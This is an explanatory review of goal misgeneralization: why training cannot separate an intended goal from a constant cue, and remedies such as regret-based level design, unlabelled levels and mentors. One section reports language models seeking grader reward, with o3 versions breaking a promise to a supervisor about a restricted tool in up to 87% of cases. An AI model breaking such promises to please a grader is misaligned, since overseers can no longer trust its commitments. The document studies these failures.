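The value estimates of PPO's critic may indicate which goal the actor has learned. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 CoinRun images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no significant difference. During play, the estimates peaked when the agent was just left of the end wall.

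The researchers then made the wall permeable. An actor that shared the critic's goal would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall and the actor to move right.

Both are consistent with training, because no agent had ever been beyond the wall, so nothing had determined what the actor should do there. Langosco and colleagues warn that an actor could therefore misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true values. This makes inspecting a critic an unreliable way to find out what an actor will pursue.

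### What remains of earlier goals

Each of these experiments tested one cue against one goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied many combinations and how an agent's whole training history affects what it pursues. They trained PPO agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. Twelve agents each learned a single goal, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of each agent on one of eight goals in a second stage, which brought the main analysis to 108 agents.

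The tests used 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that had never served as goals. Brown and Young placed each agent in mazes with each of the 276 possible pairs of objects and recorded over 100 episodes which object it reached first. They treated these frequencies as the agent's preferences.

The agents' preferences were largely consistent, though nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the scores determine an agent's choices as in the Bradley-Terry model of human preferences, so 24 scores replace 276 pairwise comparisons. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. For 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. This figure covers almost 300 agents, including others trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze.

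On average, agents followed the shape of their training goal more than its colour, but this depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross chose crosses of any colour, while one trained on a red diamond chose red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence of any feature.

Agents also kept their early goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and taught the agent little about the new one. For example, training on a red cross after a red diamond mostly increased the agent's preference for red, and the agent valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross.

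### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a list $w$ of ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers. If $\phi$ lists an object's features, the object's value is $v=\phi\cdot Sw$. The matrix $S$, which is the same for all agents, determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. The chance of reaching the object rather than nothing is $e^v/(1+e^v)$.

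The simulated training increases this chance for the current goal $g$, with a penalty for excessive certainty whose strength is $\tau$. The simulation settles when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. If there is no other object in the maze, the result is

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1/\tau-\phi_g\cdot Sw}{\|S^T\phi_g\|^2}\,S^T\phi_g.$$

The numerator is the value that the goal still lacks, and the update shares it out among the goal's features.

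As a simplified example, suppose all features learn equally fast, none affects another, all values start at zero and $1/\tau=2$. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1, so training on it adds only 1 more, split equally between red and cross. The earlier goal persists, with diamond still at 1. Red, the shared feature, rises to 1.5, while cross, the new feature, reaches only 0.5 instead of the 1 it would have gained from training on the red cross alone. The agent would therefore prefer a red diamond (2.5) to the red cross it trained on last (2.0).

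The fitted matrix also reproduces the contrast between crosses and diamonds. Starting from zero, it attributes 67% of a red cross's value to shape, but only 44% of a red diamond's value.

Brown and Young compared the model with simpler versions by measuring how far the predicted probabilities of reaching each object, or neither, were from the observed probabilities (KL divergence, where lower is better). For the last column, they fitted each version only to agents with one training stage, then used it to predict the preferences of agents with two.

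| Model | All agents | Two stages, predicted from one |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| No effect of one feature on another | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Leaving out the earlier stage made the predictions much worse, so training history matters, but the order of the stages mattered much less. The model did almost as well on agents not used for fitting (0.153). No model that adds up feature values could have done better than 0.125 on the full data, even with values fitted to each agent separately. On the data used for fitting, the model correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% when Brown and Young ignored episodes that ended at neither object.

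### Why did colour win in 2022 and shape in 2026?

Brown and Young attribute the influence of shape to a known tendency of convolutional networks, the standard type of network for processing images. But Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, and their agent followed colour, so a general bias towards shape cannot explain both results.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, had already re-examined the yellow gem by training over 1,000 agents. They noticed that shrinking the image to the agent's resolution made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. This gave the gem an unfair advantage but did not fully explain the agents' preference for it, because most of 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line in a simpler maze where both were clearly visible.

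The result changed when the alternative to the gem was a green line, which many agents chose. The network receives images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent that has learned to find the yellow line in the green channel can also find a green line there, but not a red one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that much of the apparent preference for colour comes from an arbitrary choice of channel. In mazes with a black background, an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the gem over the red line.

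They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels. Only one of the capable agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, so these agents did not generally favour colour over shape either.

Colour channels alone do not explain why the 2022 results differ from Brown and Young's 2026 results. Brown and Young's red, blue and green objects each used a single channel, which might have been expected to make colour more important, but shape usually had more influence. The particular shapes probably matter. A thin line may be harder to recognize than a cross, and the diamond, the 2026 shape most like a gem, had less influence than red or blue. The 2022 agents also had a different network, textured backgrounds, mazes of varying size and about 67 times as many training steps as one of Brown and Young's stages. Because the studies differ in all these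 ways, we cannot tell from the published results which difference was decisive.

A designer therefore cannot rely on a network's built-in preferences to select the intended goal. A preference measured with crosses may not hold for diamonds or after retraining. Ramanauskas and Şimşek compared agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. Some chose the green line and others the yellow gem. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so their averages over many agents are more reliable than their results for individual agents.

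### Cues and graders in language models

Language models make similar mistakes. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x+y-3$. In each example, the computer asked for the values of exactly two unknowns before answering. When they then asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it often asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer, as if its goal were to ask at least one question.

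Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to rely on a cue. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, describes language models trained on harmful and harmless requests written in different styles. The models learned to decide by writing style instead of by whether the request was harmful, according to IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*.

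Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, offer a simple account of how training selects among behaviours that a model already has. Suppose a model follows policy $i$ with probability $w_i$, and the policies themselves stay fixed. If two policies both earn the highest reward $r^*$ and the current average is $\bar r$, gradient ascent (on the logarithms that determine the probabilities) changes their ratio at the rate

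$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j}=(w_i-w_j)(r^*-\bar r).$$

Whichever policy starts ahead therefore extends its lead, even though the two earn equal rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained CoinRun agent runs to the end 30% of the time, seeks the coin 20% of the time and otherwise does nothing useful. By the time training has reduced the useless share to about 5%, the agent runs to the end 69% of the time and seeks the coin 26% of the time. Training a real network also changes the policies themselves, so this is at most part of the explanation.

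To demonstrate the effect, Barzdukas and colleagues taught a small language model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses identical questions labelled B, while "Bob" does the opposite. Reinforcement learning on A alone raised accuracy on A from 0.40 to 0.63 and lowered accuracy on B from 0.40 to zero. Training had selected Alice, although the model could still have answered B questions as Bob. The researchers designed this failure, so the result shows that it can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

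The most direct evidence from a large commercial model concerns the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. If the grader rewards what the developer intends, getting a high score and following the developer's intent require the same behaviour, much like reaching the end of the level and reaching the coin. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

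The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then faced a task that required it. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The grader's influence, measured as the gap between these rates, grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. It also tended to grow across 14 coding evaluations, though more strongly in some than in others. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the differences changed comparatively little.

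Højmark and colleagues cite a related sign in a newer model. In Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. This awareness alone does not show that the model acts to please the grader.

Adding a few random coins worked in CoinRun because it created levels in which pursuing the proxy goal earned less reward. Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied training would work as well here, because a model that correctly anticipates its grader can earn the same reward as one that does what the developer intends.

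## Why can comparing environments not rule out a cue that never varies?

In the CoinRun levels on which Langosco and colleagues first trained their agents, the coin was always at the end of the level. Even if an invariance method had treated each level as a separate environment, comparing them would not have shown that the coin predicts reward more reliably than the end of the level does. The same problem arises with any cue that accompanies the goal throughout training, and a short proof shows that no analysis of the training data can solve it.

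### Two rewards, one set of data

Let $R_G$ be a reward for reaching the intended goal and $R_C$ a reward for reaching the cue. Assume that $R_G(s,a)=R_C(s,a)$ for every action in every state that the agent can reach in any training environment, and that the two rewards differ in some test environment.

1. A training episode passes only through reachable states. It therefore earns the same return whether the designer rewards the goal or the cue.
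2. A policy's expected return is an average over such episodes. So $J_G^e(\pi)=J_C^e(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$ and every training environment $e$, and the same policies are optimal under both rewards.
3. The untrained agent starts with the same policy in both cases, so its first batch of observations, actions, rewards and environment labels has the same distribution. The algorithm computes the next policy from that batch, perhaps with some random numbers, so the next policy and the next batch also have the same distributions. This continues until training ends.
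4. The trained policy therefore has the same distribution under both rewards. If a test level forces a choice between goal and cue, and the agent picks the goal with probability $p$, it picks the cue with probability at most $1-p$, whichever one the designer rewarded.

An algorithm that reliably produces coin seekers for a designer who rewards the coin would also produce coin seekers for a designer who rewards reaching the end. Averaged over the two designers, the agent makes the right choice with probability at most one half.

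Step 3 applies to every loss, penalty or constraint that an algorithm computes from the data, including invariant risk minimization, bisimulation distances and environment classifiers. A penalty may favour the coin, for example because the coin takes less information to encode, but it would favour the coin just as much if the designer had meant to reward reaching the end.

More samples only give a more precise estimate of the same distribution, and more environments of the same kind only add states in which the two rewards agree.

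Agents can also learn the wrong goal even when the data distinguish it from the right one. In the keys-and-chests game, rewarding keys would have produced different data from rewarding chests, yet the agent still collected keys it didn't need. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it may have learned this proxy goal because it succeeded at collecting keys more often than at opening chests.

### Infinitely many environments may not be enough

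Kamath and colleagues consider families of environments indexed by a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, with probabilities that change continuously with $\theta$. They prove that, for some families, training on every environment with $\theta$ below 1/4 does not reveal which predictors are invariant across the whole family. For example, a light might mark the correct door 90% of the time up to $\theta=1/4$ and then become steadily less accurate, approaching 10% near $\theta=1$. The light would be 90% accurate in every training environment, even though there are infinitely many of them.

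They also prove that almost any two environments are enough to find all the invariant predictors, under two assumptions. Inputs and outputs must take finitely many values, and the probabilities must be analytic functions of the parameters, which is a strong form of smoothness. An analytic function cannot stay flat over an interval and then fall, so the second assumption excludes the light just described.

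The exceptions allowed by "almost" matter in practice. Suppose each environment has two parameters, the colour of the walls and the accuracy of the light. Two environments drawn at random will nearly always differ in both. But if a designer varies only the wall colour and keeps the light 90% accurate, the pair is an exception and the theorem does not apply. The CoinRun levels were also an exception because they kept a cue fixed.

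### Four versions of the two doors

The two-door example shows when comparing environments helps. In each version below, the light is right only 10% of the time at test, while the coin view stays as accurate as it was in training. "Invariant prediction" means choosing the reward predictor with the lowest error among those that are optimal in both A and B.

| Light in A and B | Coin view in A and B | Ordinary training follows | Invariant prediction follows | Correct at test |
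|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 75% | 80% | Light | Coin view | 10% with ordinary training, 80% with invariant prediction |
| 90% in both | 80% | Light | Light | 10% with either |
| 90% in both | 100% | Coin view | Coin view | 100% with either |
| 100% in both | 100% | Undecided | Undecided | Between 10% and 100% |

The first row is the original example. The light is right 90% of the time in both environments, so it passes the invariance test. A predictor that uses both clues also passes, and it has the lowest mean squared error, at 0.075, compared with 0.09 for the light alone and 0.16 for the coin view alone. When the clues disagree, the light is right 69% of the time, so this predictor also sends the agent to the lit door. That choice is correct for the training environments, where the light is the agent's best evidence of where the hidden coin is.

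If the agent sees the coin perfectly, ordinary training already favors following the coin, which earns 1.00, over following the light, which earns 0.90. The CoinRun agents trained with randomly placed coins in 2% of levels had a similar but weaker incentive to follow the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* trains on regret instead because pursuing the proxy goal gives nearly optimal expected return when such levels are rare.

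When both clues are perfect, they never disagree in training, so an agent earns 1.00 in A and B whether its rule for disagreements is to follow the coin, follow the light or always go left.

Chance differences between samples are not a reliable way to rule out the cue. If the light is right 90% of the time in both environments, a finite sample might show 89% in one and 91% in the other. A strict test might then reject the light, but it could reject the coin view for the same reason. Kamath and colleagues imitated sampling noise by changing the error rates in three environments by at most half a percentage point. After the change, a version of invariant risk minimization that had previously found a useful invariant predictor selected one that ignored the input. If both clues are perfect, their accuracy does not vary between samples even by chance.

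Training error can also be a poor basis for choosing between predictors that are invariant in every possible environment. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, one such predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and a second has a loss of $0.47+0.09\theta$. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, invariant risk minimization selects the second predictor, which does worse than the first wherever $\theta$ is positive.

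### An empty answer from invariant causal prediction

*On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (2024) explains that invariant causal prediction keeps only the variables that appear in every set that passes its invariance test, so it does not choose between interchangeable variables.

Suppose both clues are perfect, and the coin lies behind the left door half the time in A and 90% of the time in B, so that the empty set fails. The light alone, the coin view alone, and the pair all pass. These three sets have no variable in common, so the method returns neither clue. The guarantee of Peters and colleagues still holds, because an empty answer contains no false causes. They also show that adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes that the method can identify in principle, but that set stays empty here as long as the clues coincide.

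Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, found a milder form of this problem in real data. They looked for the causes of national fertility rates among nine variables, using continents as environments. Infant mortality and under-five mortality were so closely correlated that one could often replace the other. Three sets of variables passed the test. One contained only under-five mortality, and the other two contained infant mortality and several economic or social variables, so no variable appeared in all three.

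Heinze-Deml and colleagues also report "defining sets" to recover some information. A defining set shares at least one variable with every set that passed, and none of its smaller subsets does. Infant and under-five mortality form such a set, so at least one of them is probably a cause of fertility, but we cannot tell which from the data. The researchers found no consistent effect on fertility when they varied only one of the two in their models, but when they varied both together, every accepted model predicted higher fertility with higher child mortality.

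Keeping all the accepted models gave a realistic measure of uncertainty. The researchers left out one continent at a time and predicted how fertility had changed in its countries. Intervals meant to contain the true change at least 80% of the time did so in 88% of cases, compared with 61% for a standard prediction method that used all the variables.

In the two-door example, the light and the coin view would form a defining set. A designer could learn from this which two features to separate, but the agent still has to choose a door when those features indicate different doors.

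### What a neural network does with interchangeable cues

When several rules fit the same training data equally well, a neural network's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to prefer some solutions over others, determines which rule it learns.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, measured this bias in image classification. In their main training set, an object's colour, shape, size and orientation each identified the correct label perfectly. A training set for classifying by colour would therefore be identical to one for classifying by shape. The researchers then tested the trained networks on images whose cues indicated different labels.

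Three very different types of network all relied on colour more than any other cue, consistently across 10 random starting points. Accuracy was close to 100% when colour defined the correct answer. When any other cue defined it, two of the three types scored about 33%, which is chance level with three labels, while the third made some use of the other cues. With photographs of faces, where age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label, the networks relied most on ethnicity, which a designer may particularly want a network not to use.

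Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference by the fact that far more settings of a network's weights implement the colour rule than the less favoured rules. They relate this difference to how briefly each cue can be described. Ordinary training on the ambiguous images would most likely have led to a favoured cue, so to obtain networks that used another cue, the researchers trained them on images in which only that cue predicted the label.

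These networks classified images instead of pursuing goals, and Brown and Young's maze agents usually favoured shape. In both studies, though, the competing features predicted the training reward or labels equally well, so something else determined which one the system used.

### The same ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning

A closely related problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer infers the reward of an agent that acts optimally. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why several rewards may fit what the observer sees.

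Representational unidentifiability comes from the choice of units. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes the optimal behaviour. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This ambiguity is harmless because the agent behaves the same way with either set of rewards in every environment.

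Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards explain the observed behaviour but would lead to different behaviour in another environment. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square $x$. It may value only $x$, or it may also value square $y$ a little less and pass through it when this doesn't lengthen the path. Moving the walls can reveal which is true. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to $y$ when $y$ is at most 4 steps away and $x$ is at least 11 steps away, which shows that it values $y$ and roughly how much.

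If $K(E,\pi)$ is the set of rewards for which policy $\pi$ is optimal in environment $E$, the rewards consistent with a series of experiments $\mathcal E$ are

$$K(\mathcal E)=\bigcap_{(E,\pi)\in\mathcal E}K(E,\pi).$$

Each new environment can remove rewards from this set. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose any dynamics needs a number of environments proportional to $\log(d/\epsilon)$ to find the rewards of $d$ states to within $\epsilon$, up to the choice of units, unless the agent values all states equally. The observer first finds the best state by offering the agent choices between pairs of states, which halves the number of candidates each time, and finds the worst state in the same way. For each remaining state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds to narrow down that state's reward.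 The observer can test many states at once, so 1,024 states and a precision of 0.01 require about 10 + 10 + 7 = 27 environments.

An observer who can choose only from a limited set of environments can learn no more than they would by observing the whole set. If the coin is at the end of every available level, a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end both stay in $K(\mathcal E)$, however many levels the observer tries.

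Langosco and colleagues connect this problem to goal misgeneralization, which can arise when an agent first meets situations that distinguish between possible goals at test time. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent already has a fixed reward and only the observer is uncertain about it, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning, the training data may not determine which goal the agent acquires. Watching a trained agent in new mazes can reveal its goal, but it does not change what the agent has learned.

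### Could causal representations separate the coin from the wall?

Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across diverse environments might help a model learn the true cause of its reward. They also call goal misgeneralization in their CoinRun and maze environments "unavoidable" if the algorithm's inductive biases do not match the intended behaviour. These statements are compatible because invariance can help if the link between cue and reward varies, and in the original CoinRun levels that link was constant.

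Comparing environments is more promising for the mazes where the cheese was somewhere in a region around the corner. A method that trained on regions of several sizes and compared them might have rejected the corner as a cue sooner than ordinary training did, but Langosco and colleagues did not test one.

Another possible solution is causal representation learning, which tries to recover causal variables from raw observations such as images. A system with separate variables for the coin and the wall could in principle represent a goal that involves only one of them. But learning those variables requires suitable data. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (Bing, Wahl and colleagues, 2023) examines what invariance can contribute.

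They first assume that someone has already measured the causal variables. If the environments include every possible combination of values for these variables, the true causal predictor $f^*$ is the only one with the lowest worst-case squared error. The proof takes any rival predictor $f$ and finds a combination of values $a$ for which the two predictions differ. In an environment that fixes the variables at $a$, the rival's expected error is higher by

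$$\big(f^*(a)-f(a)\big)^2.$$

Suppose $f^*$ predicts from the coin's position and $f$ from the wall's. An environment with the coin at position 2 and the wall at position 8 could add $(2-8)^2=36$ to the error of $f$. If the two positions are the same in every environment, this term is always zero and the proof no longer works.

Learning the variables from images adds another ambiguity, which remains even with every possible environment. Bing and colleagues prove that even then, the environments determine the overall predictor but not the variables inside it. For example, an encoder could output the sum and difference of two positions instead of the positions themselves, and the rest of the network could undo the change. This doesn't affect the predictions, but a designer who wants to find a separate variable for the coin in the representation needs further assumptions.

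Causal representation learning therefore cannot separate perfectly correlated features either. But if it had already trained a model on other data to represent the coin and the wall separately, a few examples with the coin away from the wall could be enough to correct the model's goal.

### The case for prior knowledge

The training data cannot distinguish the goal from the cue, so choosing between them requires other information. The best argument for relying on prior knowledge is that it often contains evidence from other situations in which the goal and the cue did not coincide.

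Children learn words in this way. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) describes a study in which toddlers learned names for objects that varied in shape, colour and material, but only shape determined the name. By the end, the children expected a new name to apply to objects of the same shape. The paper used the same approach to teach simple neural networks to prefer shape. A learner cannot tell from a single new object whether its name refers to its shape or its colour, but this earlier experience gives the learner a good reason to choose shape.

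An agent that had seen coins and walls in many other settings could likewise have a reason to treat the coin as the goal. This is consistent with the proof, which assumes that the agent starts training with the same policy whichever reward the designer intends. A designer who chooses the agent's earlier experience to suit the intended goal adds information that the CoinRun levels lack.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tests a way to deliberately add such knowledge to language models by training them on documents related to the intended behaviour before fine-tuning. This training can implant beliefs, change how the models respond to fine-tuning and improve their behaviour in situations that fine-tuning did not cover. It worked well with fine-tuning that fully specified the behaviour, which is when a designer least needs prior knowledge. It was less effective when the documents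 only described a behaviour and neither stage of training included direct examples. The paper concludes that the method is "not a comprehensive fix" for structural deficiencies in later training.

Without such added knowledge, Langosco and colleagues expect that proxy goals will often be easier to learn than intended ones, partly because proxies may involve simpler features. The designer cannot tell which goal an agent has learned from the original training levels, where an agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end of the level can behave identically.

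## What can separate the intended goal from the cue?

A designer has several ways to supply the information that the original training levels lack. The most direct is to train in levels where the goal and the cue no longer coincide and the reward still depends on the goal. If no rewards are available in new levels, the designer can show the agent unlabelled images of those levels, let it ask a supervisor for help, or describe the goal in words.

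### How rare can distinguishing levels be?

The standard way to train across many levels is domain randomization, in which the agent trains on levels drawn at random from a generator. If some of these are distinguishing levels, the agent loses reward on them by pursuing the proxy goal, as in the 2% of CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins.

However, training never finds exactly the best policy, which matters when distinguishing levels are rare. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing, and training finds a policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, this policy may pursue the proxy goal everywhere.

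The theorem holds because the policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, where every optimal way to pursue the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, and at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Its average loss is therefore at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, for example, this loss is at most half the tolerance. But if 90% of levels in deployment are distinguishing and the policy loses more than 0.5 in each, its average return there is more than 0.45 below the best possible. The theorem shows only that maximizing average return permits such a policy. Whether training produces one depends on the network and the algorithm.

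The alternative is to minimize regret, which is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy earns:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi';\theta)-J(\pi;\theta).$$

A minimax regret policy minimizes the largest regret over all levels. The second theorem states that any policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum also earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average return in deployment, for any mix of levels from the same set. An agent that sees the whole level could in principle act optimally in every one, so the minimum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of it therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, however rare that level was in training.

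The guarantee weakens when the agent cannot tell which level it is in. Suppose a designer adds to A and B the test environment from the two-door example, where the light is right 10% of the time. The best policies earn 0.95 in A (follow the light), 0.80 in B (follow the coin view) and 0.90 in the new environment (choose the unlit door). Following the light has a regret of 0.80 in the new environment, while following the coin view has a regret of at most 0.15, in A. The minimax policy follows the coin view but switches to the light in about 6% of disagreements, which lowers the largest regret to 0.14. This policy relies mainly on the coin view but still earns 0.14 less than the best possible return in the new environment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to their bound for this unavoidable regret.

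Maximizing the worst-case return would not work as well. If walls block every path to the cheese in a maze, all policies earn zero, so an algorithm that selects levels with low returns will pick that maze. When the researchers selected levels this way, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable under most training distributions, and the agents did badly even in ordinary levels. Regret is zero in an unsolvable level, so an algorithm that selects levels with high regret will not pick it.

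### Training on levels with high regret

Regret-based environment design approximates the minimax objective by pairing the agent with an algorithm, called the adversary, that selects its training levels. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes domain randomization as the special case in which every level gets the same score, so that selection is random. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two regret-based methods. Robust prioritized level replay repeats the first three steps below, and a method called ACCEL adds the fourth:

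1. Generate random levels, run the agent in them, and estimate its regret.
2. Keep the levels with the highest estimates in a store of 4,096.
3. Train the agent on levels from the store and update their estimates.
4. Make small random changes to those levels, and store the altered versions that have high regret.

The researchers compared these methods with domain randomization in three maze games on a 13 × 13 grid. They varied the proportion of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% and included 0% and 100% for comparison.

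| Game | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Randomization fails below about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1% distinguishing levels, and some succeeded with fewer, because they selected these levels much more often than the generator produced them. ACCEL with exact regret was the most robust combination, succeeding in all three games at every nonzero proportion of distinguishing levels. The researchers could calculate exact regret because the mazes were simple enough to solve with a graph algorithm.

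Longer training only partly made up for the scarcity of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the cue. In the dish game, when 0.1% of levels did so, agents trained with randomization gradually learned the intended goal after 200 million steps. With even fewer such levels, 1.5 billion steps of randomization did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The cue's prominence also mattered. The agent's input showed the dish in six channels and the cheese in one, which made the dish easier to learn. When each had a single channel, all the methods were fairly robust even at low proportions. Extra channels for the dish made randomization perform much worse but had little effect on the regret-based methods. A designer therefore cannot assume that a threshold such as 1% from one task will hold in another.

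In another test, the cheese in the distinguishing levels was always within a square around the corner. Randomization did badly for every size of square, while the regret-based methods sometimes learned to find cheese anywhere in the maze. This suggests that levels can help even if they separate the goal from the cue only slightly, as long as the agent sees enough of them.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

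Most tasks have no algorithm that calculates the best possible return, so these experiments estimated regret as the highest return the agent had ever earned in a level minus its current average there. In the keys and chests task, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization.

Suppose a level has three chests, and the agent spends so long collecting keys that it opens only one. If it has never opened more than one there, its estimated regret is zero, although it could have opened two more, so the adversary does not prioritise the level. Chance successes are especially unlikely in this game's distinguishing levels because they contain few chests. The problem apparently affected ACCEL more than level replay because ACCEL also makes altered copies of levels with high estimated regret.

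*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) seeks better estimates of regret. *Dreaming in Code* instead selects levels that the agent solves only some of the time. That rule could miss the most informative levels, because a level that the agent always fails by pursuing the proxy goal has the same zero success rate as an impossible one.

### The levels must be reachable and correctly rewarded

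A regret-based method can train on distinguishing levels only if it can produce them. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed ACCEL to move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, the agent learned the intended goal even though the generator produced no distinguishing levels. This is consistent with the proof that training data cannot separate two rewards that always agree, because the changes put the agent in states where the rewards differ.

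The position of the cheese can vary only if a designer makes it adjustable. A designer who doesn't suspect that the policy could learn to seek the corner instead of the cheese may leave the position fixed. *COvolve* (2026) uses language models to generate both environments and policies in an adversarial game, which might produce variations that a designer would not have listed.

The reward also has to be correct in the new levels. If the designer had rewarded reaching the corner as a convenient substitute for reaching the cheese, moving the cheese would only have strengthened the proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. Timing may matter too, because the agents Brown and Young trained kept goals from earlier stages. An agent that sees distinguishing levels only late in training might therefore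 keep some of its proxy goal.

### Unlabelled levels and one human answer

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, used new levels without any rewards. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), is proprietary, so the paper gives only an outline. It draws on the idea of diversification, in which several models fit the same labelled data but rely on different features. The procedure had five steps:

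1. Train an agent in levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and record which situations bring reward.
2. Explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins, saving images from the first 50 steps of each.
3. Compare the old and new images to form two hypotheses about the reward. One turned out to reward getting the coin, and the other reaching the end.
4. Show a person an image that scores highly under each hypothesis, and ask which one shows success.
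5. Train for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis as the reward.

The researchers then tested four policies in 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that always heads right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE without the human answer | 65.42% |
| ACE with the human answer | 71.70% |

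The simple rule shows how often a policy gets the coin by accident. The standard agent did only 3.6 percentage points better, perhaps because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. ACE did 16.2 points better, and it also turned back for a coin that the standard agent had left behind. This is good evidence that its goal had changed, but ACE still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Some of its gain may have come from extra practice in the new levels. The paper does not test a standard agent with the same practice, or report how much the results vary between training runs.

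The new images could show that "coin" and "end" were different hypotheses, but not which one the designer intended. The agent learned this from the person's answer. Without that answer, the agent maximized the average of the two rewards, which works when it can collect the coin on the way to the end. In the two-door example, an agent that weighted both clues equally would have no basis for choosing when they conflicted.

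One yes-or-no answer is enough to distinguish two hypotheses about the intended goal, and distinguishing eight takes at least three. The answers are of little use if the intended goal is not among the hypotheses.

### Asking a supervisor

A designer can also leave the agent's goal unchanged and let the agent ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one PPO agent with the coin at the end of the level and a second, which served as the expert, with randomly placed coins. Whenever the first agent asked for help in a test level, the expert chose its next action.

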